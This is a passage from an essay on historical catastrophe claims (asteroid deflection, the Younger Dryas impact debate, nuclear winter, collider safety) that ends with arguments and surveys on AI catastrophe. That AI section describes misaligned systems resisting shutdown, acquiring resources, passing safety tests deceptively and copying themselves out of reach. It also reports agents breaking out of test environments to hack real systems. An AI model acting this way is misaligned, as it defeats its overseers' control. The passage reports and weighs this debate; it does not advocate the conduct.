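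NASA created its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016 to fund searches, issue warnings and plan a response. In September 2022 its DART spacecraft deliberately crashed into Dimorphos, a body about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger asteroid. The mission aimed to shorten that orbit by at least 73 seconds, according to *Crash scene investigator* (Winder, 2024). The impact shortened it by 33 minutes, partly because the debris flying off gave Dimorphos an extra push.

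The collision changed Dimorphos's speed by only 2.6 millimetres a second, enough to move an object about 80 kilometres in a year. For an asteroid orbiting the Sun, such a push also changes how long each orbit takes, which can make the displacement grow about three times as fast, or roughly 250 kilometres a year. At that rate, moving the asteroid by the Earth's radius, 6,400 kilometres, would take about 25 years. A heavier or faster spacecraft could do it sooner, but deflecting an asteroid by collision is of little use unless a survey finds it early.

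DART carried no explosives, which weakens the claim that planetary defence must lead to weapons in space. It does not fully answer Sagan's concern that asteroids could be redirected as weapons. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues against treating this as a serious near-term threat. The DART figures support that view, since an attacker would have to wait years for a weapon that other countries could track and perhaps deflect. Asteroids that are too large, or found too late, for a collision to work are a harder problem. Green reports that most scientists regard a nuclear explosion as the best option in extreme cases, and perhaps the only one, but disarmament and space treaties weigh against using it.

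### How the estimate for 2024 YR4 rose and fell

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide. Three monitoring centres soon calculated that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) report in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* that the probability passed 1 per cent in late January, which raised the asteroid to level 3 on the ten-point Torino scale of impact danger. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which links observatories and space agencies, issued its first official notification of a potential impact on 29 January.

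The probability kept rising. According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), it reached 3.1 per cent on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The next day it fell to 1.5 per cent, then to 0.28 per cent, and within days to 0.004 per cent. The European Space Agency's own calculations peaked at 2.8 per cent, and the agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes the rise and fall as an expected pattern.

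This pattern arises because observations narrow the range of places where the asteroid could be. Suppose that on the day of the encounter it could be anywhere along a line 1.3 million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so if it lies on the line, the chance of a hit is 1 per cent. If better observations shorten the line to 430,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 per cent, although the asteroid's path has not changed. If further observations shorten the line so that the Earth lies beyond its end, the chance falls to almost nothing. Even when the chance was 3 per cent, this was by far the most likely outcome.

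As the asteroid faded, astronomers moved to larger telescopes and used the warning network to share their schedules. They kept some overlap so that no result depended on a single observatory. By late March the asteroid was too faint for any telescope on the ground to see. It no longer threatened the Earth, but it could still hit the Moon, and the chance of that had grown to about 4 per cent by the time observations stopped.

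In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that three groups measured its position by different methods and their results agreed. The new data cut the uncertainty in the 2032 prediction by a factor of 32. The asteroid will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the centre of the Moon, give or take 800. The observations also ruled out any impact with the Earth in the next 100 years.

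### Why agreement was comparatively easy

Asteroids are unusually easy to count. People who disagree about the danger can look separately for evidence on how many asteroids there are, how often they strike and how many people an impact would kill. Most disputes about a particular asteroid end within weeks or years, when astronomers measure its position again.

Observers in different countries can make those measurements without anyone's permission. NASA could not have hidden or invented the asteroid 2024 YR4, because telescopes on several continents were tracking it and the European Space Agency was calculating its own odds of an impact. Because neither astronomers nor weapons laboratories controlled the evidence, suspicion about their motives mattered less.

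No industry profits from asteroids being on course for the Earth. Some people stood to gain from taking the hazard seriously, but hardly anyone stood to lose more than a small share of a research budget. Unlike the agencies that watch for asteroids, AI oversight bodies must deal with companies that profit from AI systems and control much of the access to them.

These advantages apply mainly to finding asteroids and calculating their paths. Governments have agreed on much less about who would decide whether to deflect one, who would pay, and who would be liable if the attempt moved the point of impact from one country to another. *Enabling planetary defense* (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026) argues that the asteroid 2024 YR4 showed the need for international agreements that are ready to use.

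## Catastrophe claims that were rejected, reduced or settled by calculation

Cuvier, Chladni, Bretz and the Alvarez team all turned out to be largely right. Many other scientists who argued for a catastrophe did not win their case, and a history that left them out would make such claims look more successful than they have been. Colleagues rejected some of these claims and accepted others only in a milder form. In a few cases, before anyone ran an experiment, physicists calculated whether it could destroy the world.

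### The Younger Dryas impact hypothesis

About 12,900 years ago, as the last ice age was ending, much of the northern hemisphere turned cold again for some 1,200 years, a period geologists call the Younger Dryas. Around the same time, mammoths, mastodons and many other large animals were disappearing from North America, and people there stopped making the stone spear points of the Clovis culture. In 2007 Richard Firestone, a nuclear chemist at Berkeley, and his colleagues proposed that a comet or asteroid had caused all three changes by exploding over the North American ice sheet or striking it.

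Their evidence closely resembled the Alvarez team's. They reported that a thin layer at sites across the continent contained iridium, magnetic spherules, soot and microscopic diamonds. At several sites the bones of extinct animals lay below this layer but not above it.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the results. In 2009 Todd Surovell and his colleagues counted magnetic spherules at seven sites, two of which Firestone's team had also studied, and found no distinctive peak at the right level. Supporters answered that Surovell's team had not followed the original procedure, and in 2012 some supporters reported finding the spherules. In 2010 Tyrone Daulton and his colleagues examined the supposed diamonds and identified them as other forms of carbon.

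Dating was a second problem. A single impact should have left its debris everywhere at once. In 2014 David Meltzer and his colleagues reviewed 29 sites where supporters had reported the layer and concluded that only three had reliable dates close to the start of the Younger Dryas. Supporters replied the next year with a statistical analysis in which the dates from 23 sites were consistent with a single event. But radiocarbon dates of this age are often uncertain by a century or more, so layers that formed at somewhat different times can also appear consistent with a single event.

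Critics Holliday, Daulton and colleagues (2023) then published *Comprehensive refutation of the Younger Dryas Impact Hypothesis (YDIH)*, a review of about 96,000 words. They argued that supporters had relied on flawed methods and on observations that others could not reproduce, and that no evidence showed a catastrophe had reduced the human population or killed off the large animals. They also complained that supporters had published varied and sometimes conflicting versions of the hypothesis, which makes it hard to test.

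Martin Sweatman, one of the supporters, replied with Powell and colleagues in *Rebuttal of Holliday et al.’s comprehensive Gish gallop* that researchers had found some combination of diamonds, spherules and platinum at more than 50 sites on five continents. (A "Gish gallop" is a debating tactic that buries an opponent in weak arguments.) In *Rejection of Holliday et al.'s comprehensive Gish gallop* (2024), Sweatman wrote that the main disagreements were about interpretation, for example of radiocarbon dates, and that this did not amount to a refutation. He explained in *New paper published* (2024) that the journal that had published the review limited the length of replies, so he and his colleagues published a summary there and the full version elsewhere. The critics answered in *Rebuttal of Sweatman, Powell, and West's “Rejection”* (2024) that supporters had still not dealt with the contradictory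 evidence. Moore, Powell and colleagues accused the critics of misdescribing the studies they reviewed, in *Holliday et al. (2023): Systematic Misrepresentations of Younger Dryas Impact Evidence*.

In 2025 supporters reported shocked quartz from three Clovis-age sites, and metallic particles from mud of about the right age in Baffin Bay. Many of the quartz grains have irregular fractures filled with glass, which are less distinctive than the parallel planes in the K–Pg grains. The supporters also have no crater. Some had hoped that a 31-kilometre crater beneath the Greenland ice, announced in 2018, was the right age, but in 2022 geologists dated it to about 58 million years ago. Supporters say that an explosion in the air need not leave a crater. That may be true, but it means their hypothesis can't be tested by looking for a crater, as the Alvarez hypothesis was.

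Markers at fifty sites would be overwhelming evidence if researchers had identified them reliably and the layers were all the same age. If most of the identifications came from one unreliable procedure, the fifty sites count for little more than one, like the three hundred witnesses at Barbotan. The blind tests at Gubbio settled a similar question about iridium, and a blind test that both sides agreed on beforehand would be more useful here than more rebuttals.

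The critics of a continent-wide catastrophe have the better case, but a smaller event remains possible. In 2013 Michail Petaev and his colleagues found a spike of platinum in Greenland ice from about the start of the Younger Dryas, and suggested that the platinum came from an iron meteorite. Ten years later Petaev co-wrote the refutation. The two positions are compatible, because a meteorite could have left platinum in the ice without wiping out the mammoths.

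### Velikovsky and the cycle of extinctions

In *Worlds in Collision* (1950), the psychoanalyst Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that Jupiter had ejected Venus as a comet, which passed close to the Earth around 1500 BC and caused the plagues described in Exodus. He relied mainly on similarities between the myths of different peoples. To escape Jupiter's gravity, Venus would have had to leave at about 60 kilometres a second, and an ejection that violent would have vaporised it. Some astronomers threatened to boycott the publisher's textbooks, and the publisher dropped the book even though it was a bestseller. Velikovsky's admirers compared him to Galileo, but scientists' hostility to a claim is poor evidence that it is true, since they have also been hostile to many false ones.

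A much more serious idea was that extinctions follow a regular cycle. In 1984 the palaeontologists David Raup and Jack Sepkoski found that extinctions of marine animal families over the past 250 million years peaked about every 26 million years. Two groups of astronomers suggested that the Sun had an unseen companion star, soon nicknamed Nemesis, which regularly sent comets towards the Earth. Critics objected that uncertain dates and the choice of which peaks to count could create an apparent cycle, and that 250 million years covers fewer than ten full cycles. Infrared surveys have since found no such star. Some later analyses still detect a cycle of about 27 million years in the fossils, but nobody has established a cause.

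### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere in a runaway nuclear reaction. He took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theoretical division, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Nobody could test this by experiment, because the test would have killed everyone if Teller was right.

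Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 Los Alamos report, a year after the first bomb test. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide hard enough to fuse. For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region of air must gain energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. The main loss is radiation that electrons give off as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so it escapes instead of heating the gas.

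The three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they lacked data. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei react almost every time they touch, so they gave each nucleus a target area of 2 barns (a barn is a unit of area used for nuclei). Experiments with lighter particles striking nitrogen had given no more than about an eighth of a barn. They also assumed that all the energy from a reaction stays where it is released.

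Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the temperature rose. Its lowest value was 1.6, at a little over 10 million electronvolts (about 100 billion degrees), which is roughly a thousand times hotter than the inside of an exploding fission bomb.

A bomb would also have to heat enough air, so safety did not rest only on the margin of 1.6, which seems thin for a risk to the whole planet. At 10 million electronvolts, nuclei travel tens of metres before losing their energy, so they would escape a smaller hot region before they could sustain the reaction. The report's example is a sphere of air 57 metres in radius. Heating just the nuclei in that sphere would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, whereas the first bomb fissioned about one kilogram. In a larger fireball,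 the radiation would also collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off even more energy.

The report's abstract, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, states that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". The physicists admitted their argument was complex and lacked good experimental data, and recommended further work. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, who later argued for defences against small asteroids, repeated the analysis in more detail. They found that even the oceans could not sustain such a reaction without about twenty times their actual deuterium (heavy hydrogen) content and a 20-million-megaton bomb to start it.

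Participants disagreed about how much risk the project had accepted. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Arthur Compton, a project leader, in 1959. By her account, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly less. In 1976, Bethe denied that such a figure had ever existed: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

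The 1946 calculation supports Bethe in one respect, because it compares two rates of energy and yields no probability. A probability could come only from doubt about whether the physicists had left something out. But Compton was right to ask how much doubt was acceptable. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance means about 7,000 expected deaths, even without counting future generations.

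### The nuclear winter model of 1983

By the 1980s there were enough nuclear weapons to raise a different fear. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from fires after a nuclear war could block sunlight over much of the northern hemisphere. In *Nuclear winter*, Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983), including Carl Sagan, estimated the effect on temperature by adapting models of volcanic dust. Brian Toon had also calculated how long dust from the Alvarez asteroid would have blocked the Sun.

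The mechanism starts when bombs set cities on fire. The fires produce soot, which absorbs sunlight very well, and hot air carries some of the soot upwards before rain can wash it out. Sunlight then warms the soot and the air around it, which makes them rise further, into the stratosphere. Almost no rain falls there, so the soot can stay for years, spreading around the world and shading the ground.

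In the team's main scenario, a 5,000-megaton nuclear war, land temperatures fell to about −20°C within a month and stayed below normal for about 300 days. The team warned that humans might not survive such a war. However, the model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column. It could not represent winds or how oceans warm nearby land, and it handled only crudely how rain removes smoke.

The policy debate began almost at once, and people on every side used the nuclear winter research to defend what they already wanted. In an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) called for cutting the world's arsenals to a small percentage of their size, below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a history of the research, reports that he put that level at 500 to 2,000 warheads. Teller, by then a leading advocate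 of nuclear weapons, called Sagan a "propagandizer" and stressed the uncertainties. President Reagan cited nuclear winter in support of missile defence, and the Soviet government cited it in support of its own arms control proposals.

### Milder results, but no refutation

Three-dimensional models soon reduced the estimates. Thompson and Schneider (1986) concluded in *Nuclear winter reappraised* that the cooling would be smaller and shorter than the 1983 team had thought, more like a nuclear autumn than a nuclear winter. They considered human extinction from the cold extremely unlikely. That November, Seitz (1986) wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that the theory was dead. His article, *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, opened with Sagan's own remark that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than others.

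Seitz went too far. The new models had weakened the claim that a nuclear war would freeze the continents for months, but much milder cooling can make farming collapse. A few cold nights during the growing season can ruin a rice crop, so a nuclear autumn could still starve people in countries that no bomb had hit.

In *Climate and Smoke* (1990), Turco, Toon and colleagues, the original team, reviewed their own work. They had overestimated some of the fuel in cities, and the newest figures for construction timber were one-half to one-third of the earliest ones. But they had underestimated by a factor of five or six how much soot the fuel would produce. They now thought that rain would promptly remove at most 10 to 25 per cent of the soot, whereas they had earlier assumed it would remove 25 to 50 per cent of the smoke.

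These corrections largely cancelled out. The team now expected land in the northern mid-latitudes to cool by 10 to 20°C on average, compared with 10 to 25°C in 1983. The reduction is larger than these ranges suggest, because the new figures were for midsummer, when blocking the Sun has the greatest effect, while the old ones assumed the year's average sunlight. Other groups had also found significant cooling, so the result did not depend on this team's choices alone. This matters because there is reason to be wary when scientists revise many uncertain numbers and arrive close to their original answer.

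Interest faded when the Cold War ended but revived in 2007, when Toon, Alan Robock and their colleagues modelled a war between India and Pakistan. They found that it would cool the world by an average of about 1.25°C for years and reduce rain and snow by about 10 per cent. For a large war between the United States and Russia, they calculated a cooling of 7 to 8°C. In *Nuclear Winter*, Appel (2009) quotes Robock and Toon as saying that the models of the 1980s could not simulate how the smoke rises and persists, or how slowly the oceans warm again. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* summarises later work in which the cooling begins within weeks and is greatest two to three years after the war.

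### What the weapons laboratories found

In 2018 Jon Reisner and his colleagues at Los Alamos simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found no nuclear winter. An earlier team led by Michael Mills had simulated the same war with the same climate model and found that the world would cool by 1.1°C in the first year and by as much as 1.6°C later. Scouras and colleagues trace the difference to what happens before the climate model starts. Reisner's team simulated a fire with less fuel, which did not become a firestorm, so most of its soot stayed low enough for rain to remove.

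A firestorm is a fire so intense that it draws in wind from all sides and sends a column of smoke high into the air. The Hiroshima bomb started one, but the Nagasaki bomb did not. Estimates of nuclear winter therefore depend heavily on how modern cities would burn, which nobody can test at full scale.

In 2020 a team at Livermore, the other main American laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, obtained results between Reisner's and Mills's. In its simulation, the smoke rose higher and cooled the climate more than in Reisner's, but the effects did not last as long as Mills had calculated.

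In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), the historian Andrew Ross argues that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe effects, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to play them down. He attributes this partly to the laboratories' interest in a strategy that includes the option of striking first. The laboratories do have that interest, and many of the civilian scientists openly favour disarmament. But the Livermore study does not fit the pattern well, because Livermore is also a weapons laboratory and it found larger effects than Los Alamos had. The disagreement is about fuel and fire, so researchers can investigate it without judging either side's motives.

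Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The review did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It proposed four scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 detonations, and noted that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than the world now has. At the launch, the committee urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes (Exchange Monitor, *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*).

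The committee concluded that there was too little modelling to say how severe the effects would be. It found the greatest uncertainty in how cities would burn and how societies would respond. Uncertainty also compounds along the chain from bomb to fire to soot to climate to harvest. With five steps that could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the final answer could be wrong by a factor of 32 if all the errors pointed the same way, though a factor of about five would be more typical if the errors were independent.

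The committee therefore recommended that several groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. Researchers largely agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth severely, but still disagree about how much would get there.

### Particle colliders and cosmic rays

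In 1999 news reports raised the possibility that a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), might destroy the Earth. Colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Physicists considered three ways a collision might cause a catastrophe. It might create a black hole that swallowed the planet. It might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it might tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

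The main argument that particle colliders are safe is that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce. The Moon is still there, so such collisions must be harmless or extremely unlikely to do harm.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a gap in this simple version. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the products keep moving very fast and might pass straight through. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the products can be nearly at rest and have more time to react with the matter around them. Arnon Dar and his colleagues at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, dealt with this by considering cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. If these collisions produced dangerous strangelets, some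 would slow down, end up inside newly forming stars and make those stars explode. Astronomers see few exploding stars, so dangerous strangelets must be rare. The team calculated that the risk was below 2 in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

They called this a "safe and stringent upper bound". The physicist Adrian Kent disagreed. Over ten years, the limit allowed a risk of 2 in 100 million, which for 6 billion people means an average of 120 deaths. Kent pointed out that nobody would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public. The comparison is a fair test of whether the limit was low enough, but the true risk could have been far below that limit.

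In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another flaw in the safety argument, which had been used to justify running RHIC since 2000. Some of the evidence was that the Earth had survived, but if it had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe that. They avoided this problem by using the Earth's age. If cosmic disasters often destroyed planets, most surviving observers should live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion a year.

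Most fears about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine at CERN, concerned black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered them in 2008 with three arguments. First, several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth, which has survived. Third, even if they were stable and had no charge, either they would grow too slowly to matter within the Earth's lifetime, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars, such as white dwarfs, that astronomers can still see.

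### When the safety argument may be wrong

Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody can be that sure of an argument. Ord and colleagues point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is sound, and they give a formula for the full risk:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

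Here X is the catastrophe, A means the safety argument is sound, and ¬A means it is flawed. P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|¬A) is its probability if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, and the chance that its argument is flawed is one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues assume, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is also one in a thousand. The first term of the formula is then 0.000000001 × 0.999, or just under one in a billion. The second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

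A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals. If each of the roughly 30 steps in the argument about strangelets had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are obvious. In 1954 American weapons scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked how one form of lithium in it would react. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the boat's crew.

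The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is the hardest number to estimate, and the total risk depends heavily on it. If that chance is one in ten, the total risk in the example is about one in 10,000. If it is one in a million, the total is about two in a billion. A flaw does not make disaster likely, because the conclusion may still be true for other reasons. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument about RHIC, for instance, the upper limit on the risk went down.

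Ord and colleagues concluded that the LHC's safety report should not be the final word. They supposed that society would accept an average of 1,000 deaths from the machine. Even if the chance of a flaw in the report were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they saw no argument for a figure that low. A physicist could argue for a low figure because each danger required several unconfirmed ideas to be true at once, but the report would need to include that argument.

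One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it is no more likely to do so than holding it. Having several independent arguments for safety also reduces the chance of error. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano's three arguments share some of the same physics, so they gain only part of this protection.

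The correction matters only when the calculated risk is tiny. If a model gave a 10 per cent chance that a particular nuclear war would cause severe cooling, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model was wrong would change that figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

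## What AI experts believe about catastrophe, and why they disagree

The physicists who studied whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air compared how fast the reaction would gain energy with how fast it would lose it. Nobody has a theory of AI that allows a similar calculation. Researchers instead argue from premises about how AI systems will develop and behave, and many state a personal probability of catastrophe, called "p(doom)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers, lists figures from below 0.01 per cent to 99.9 per cent.

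### The argument in four premises

Writers put the argument for AI catastrophe in different ways, but most versions rely on these premises:

1. Companies will build AI systems far more capable than people at the skills that bring power, such as scientific research, planning, hacking and persuasion. Researchers call such a system a superintelligence.
2. Developers will not reliably give these systems the aims they intend.
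3. Money, computers and freedom from being switched off are useful for most aims, so a system with unintended aims will tend to seek them.
4. Once a superintelligence acts on the wrong aims, people will not be able to correct the failure.

If all four are true, humans will permanently lose control of the future. They may also die out if the system takes resources they need or removes them as an obstacle.

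Many researchers doubt that current methods can lead to a superintelligence. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent thought that scaling up those methods was unlikely to produce even artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people (cited in O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). But the premise requires only that some method works. Expectations have also changed quickly. In 2022, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In 2023, they gave the same odds for 2047 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

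The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a deeper objection in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that skill at many tasks has a ceiling. For example, nobody can predict an election much better than the best human forecasters, because the world is too unpredictable. This is plausible for forecasting and perhaps for persuasion, but less so for hacking, where a machine can try thousands of attacks and see at once which work.

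The second premise comes from how developers make AI systems. They adjust a system until its behaviour scores well in training, rather than writing its aims into it, and many different aims could produce the same behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, compare this to evolution, which selected people for having children and produced a species that invented contraception. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the problem as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues asked about this problem, 54 per cent called it very important or one of the most important in the field.

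Narayanan and Kapoor answer that businesses do not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable on minor ones, so a badly misaligned system would fail early and its developers would fix it. Experience so far gives them some support. OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of its coding agents at work and found no high-severity incidents, as the computer scientist Cal Newport notes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

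Good behaviour in a safety test is weaker evidence of good aims if the system can recognise the test. Suppose a system with the intended aims passes 99 per cent of the time, and a misaligned system that recognises the test passes 90 per cent of the time. A pass is then only 1.1 times as likely from the first system as from the second, so it should hardly change anyone's opinion. However, a misaligned system would have to keep up this behaviour over millions of interactions, which is much harder than passing one test.

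AI safety researchers call the third premise "instrumental convergence". Suppose a company tells a system to complete a month-long project. The system cannot finish if someone switches it off, and more money and computers would help. If it plans well, it has a reason to prevent a shutdown and to acquire more of both, even though nobody gave it a desire for power. This argument does not depend on an instinct for dominance, so a common objection does not address it. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent sceptic about catastrophe, has long argued that people seek dominance because they evolved as social animals, and that machines have no such instinct.

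A better objection is that a system will not always take a step that would be useful to it. Most people would find more money useful, but they do not steal it, because they have other values and might be caught. Grace and colleagues asked how likely the most advanced AI of 2043 was to have each of eleven traits, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one the median respondent thought less likely than not.

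Newport adds that the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, an agent that runs for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few restrictions. He thinks companies could stop developing these agents and lose almost no revenue. He may underestimate how much customers will pay for systems that need little supervision. But some people who fear catastrophe also think agents are optional. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop AI that answers questions without pursuing goals of its own.

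Switching the machine off, the obvious reply to the fourth premise, might fail because a superintelligence could foresee it and behave well until it had copied itself elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that engineers normally learn from failures, but the first failure with a superintelligence might leave nobody able to try again.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks this still falls well short of extinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he complains that nobody has explained convincingly how a hostile superintelligence would kill every person, and that those who predict it know nothing about how wars work. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a chess beginner can predict that a grandmaster will win without knowing how. The comparison is fair, but it makes their prediction very hard to check. Marcus's objection is much stronger against extinction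 than against a permanent loss of control, which might not involve a war.

The argument needs all four premises, so its probability is found by multiplying the probabilities of the premises, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Someone who gives them 90, 70, 70 and 60 per cent gets a 26 per cent chance of catastrophe, while someone who gives them 50, 20, 20 and 10 per cent gets 0.2 per cent. Neither person is certain about any premise, yet their results differ more than a hundredfold. The calculation leaves out other routes to disaster, such as people using AI to design a virus.

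### Who holds which view

Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of all four premises. They called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they want an international ban on building superintelligence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Yudkowsky's probability of doom above 95 per cent.

Hinton, Bengio and many researchers at AI companies think catastrophe is a serious possibility but not the most likely outcome. Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Bengio's figure is about 20 per cent. People in this group tend to think developers have not yet learned to give AI systems the right aims, but still might.

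These figures are hard to compare because people mean different things by doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on alignment (the work of giving AI the intended aims), at 46 per cent. Christiano published that figure in 2023 as the chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. The estimate for an AI takeover was 22 per cent.

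Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They accept that AI can do great harm, and they think governments should prepare to withstand many kinds of harm. They oppose drastic measures against a superintelligence that may never exist.

LeCun is the most dismissive. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments at several companies and hacked real computer systems. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun called these incidents "totally preventable" and said the agents had done exactly what people asked, in badly designed test environments. He may be right about the cause, but a system that does what it was told in a way its developers did not want is still an example of the second premise. Preventing such accidents also depends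 on companies actually doing the better engineering.

Other critics want attention to go first to the harm AI is already doing. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven calls vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Marcus argues that such talk has made the leading companies richer, because investors invest more each time they hear how powerful AI will become. These objections concern how people discuss and respond to the risk of catastrophe, and they could be correct even if that risk were high.

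### What the surveys asked

Prominent people may not represent their field, so several groups have surveyed AI researchers more widely. AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group led by Katja Grace, ran the largest survey to ask for probabilities. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered. A team at University College London (UCL) asked an open question in the summer of 2024. Severin Field surveyed 111 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

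In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other questions. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk polled the leading AI safety figures due to attend.

| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | 88 superforecasters and 74 experts in various fields | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts |
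| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | AI causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| UCL, 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers | The one thing that most worried them about AI | 3.4% named existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control |
| Field, 2025 | 111 AI researchers, engineers and students | Whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% agreed |
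| Summit poll, 2026 | 59 people, mostly working on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | Median 25% |

The AI Impacts result reflects opinion from before three years of rapid progress. The group ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results when it answered critics in its *FAQ*.

### How wording changes the answer

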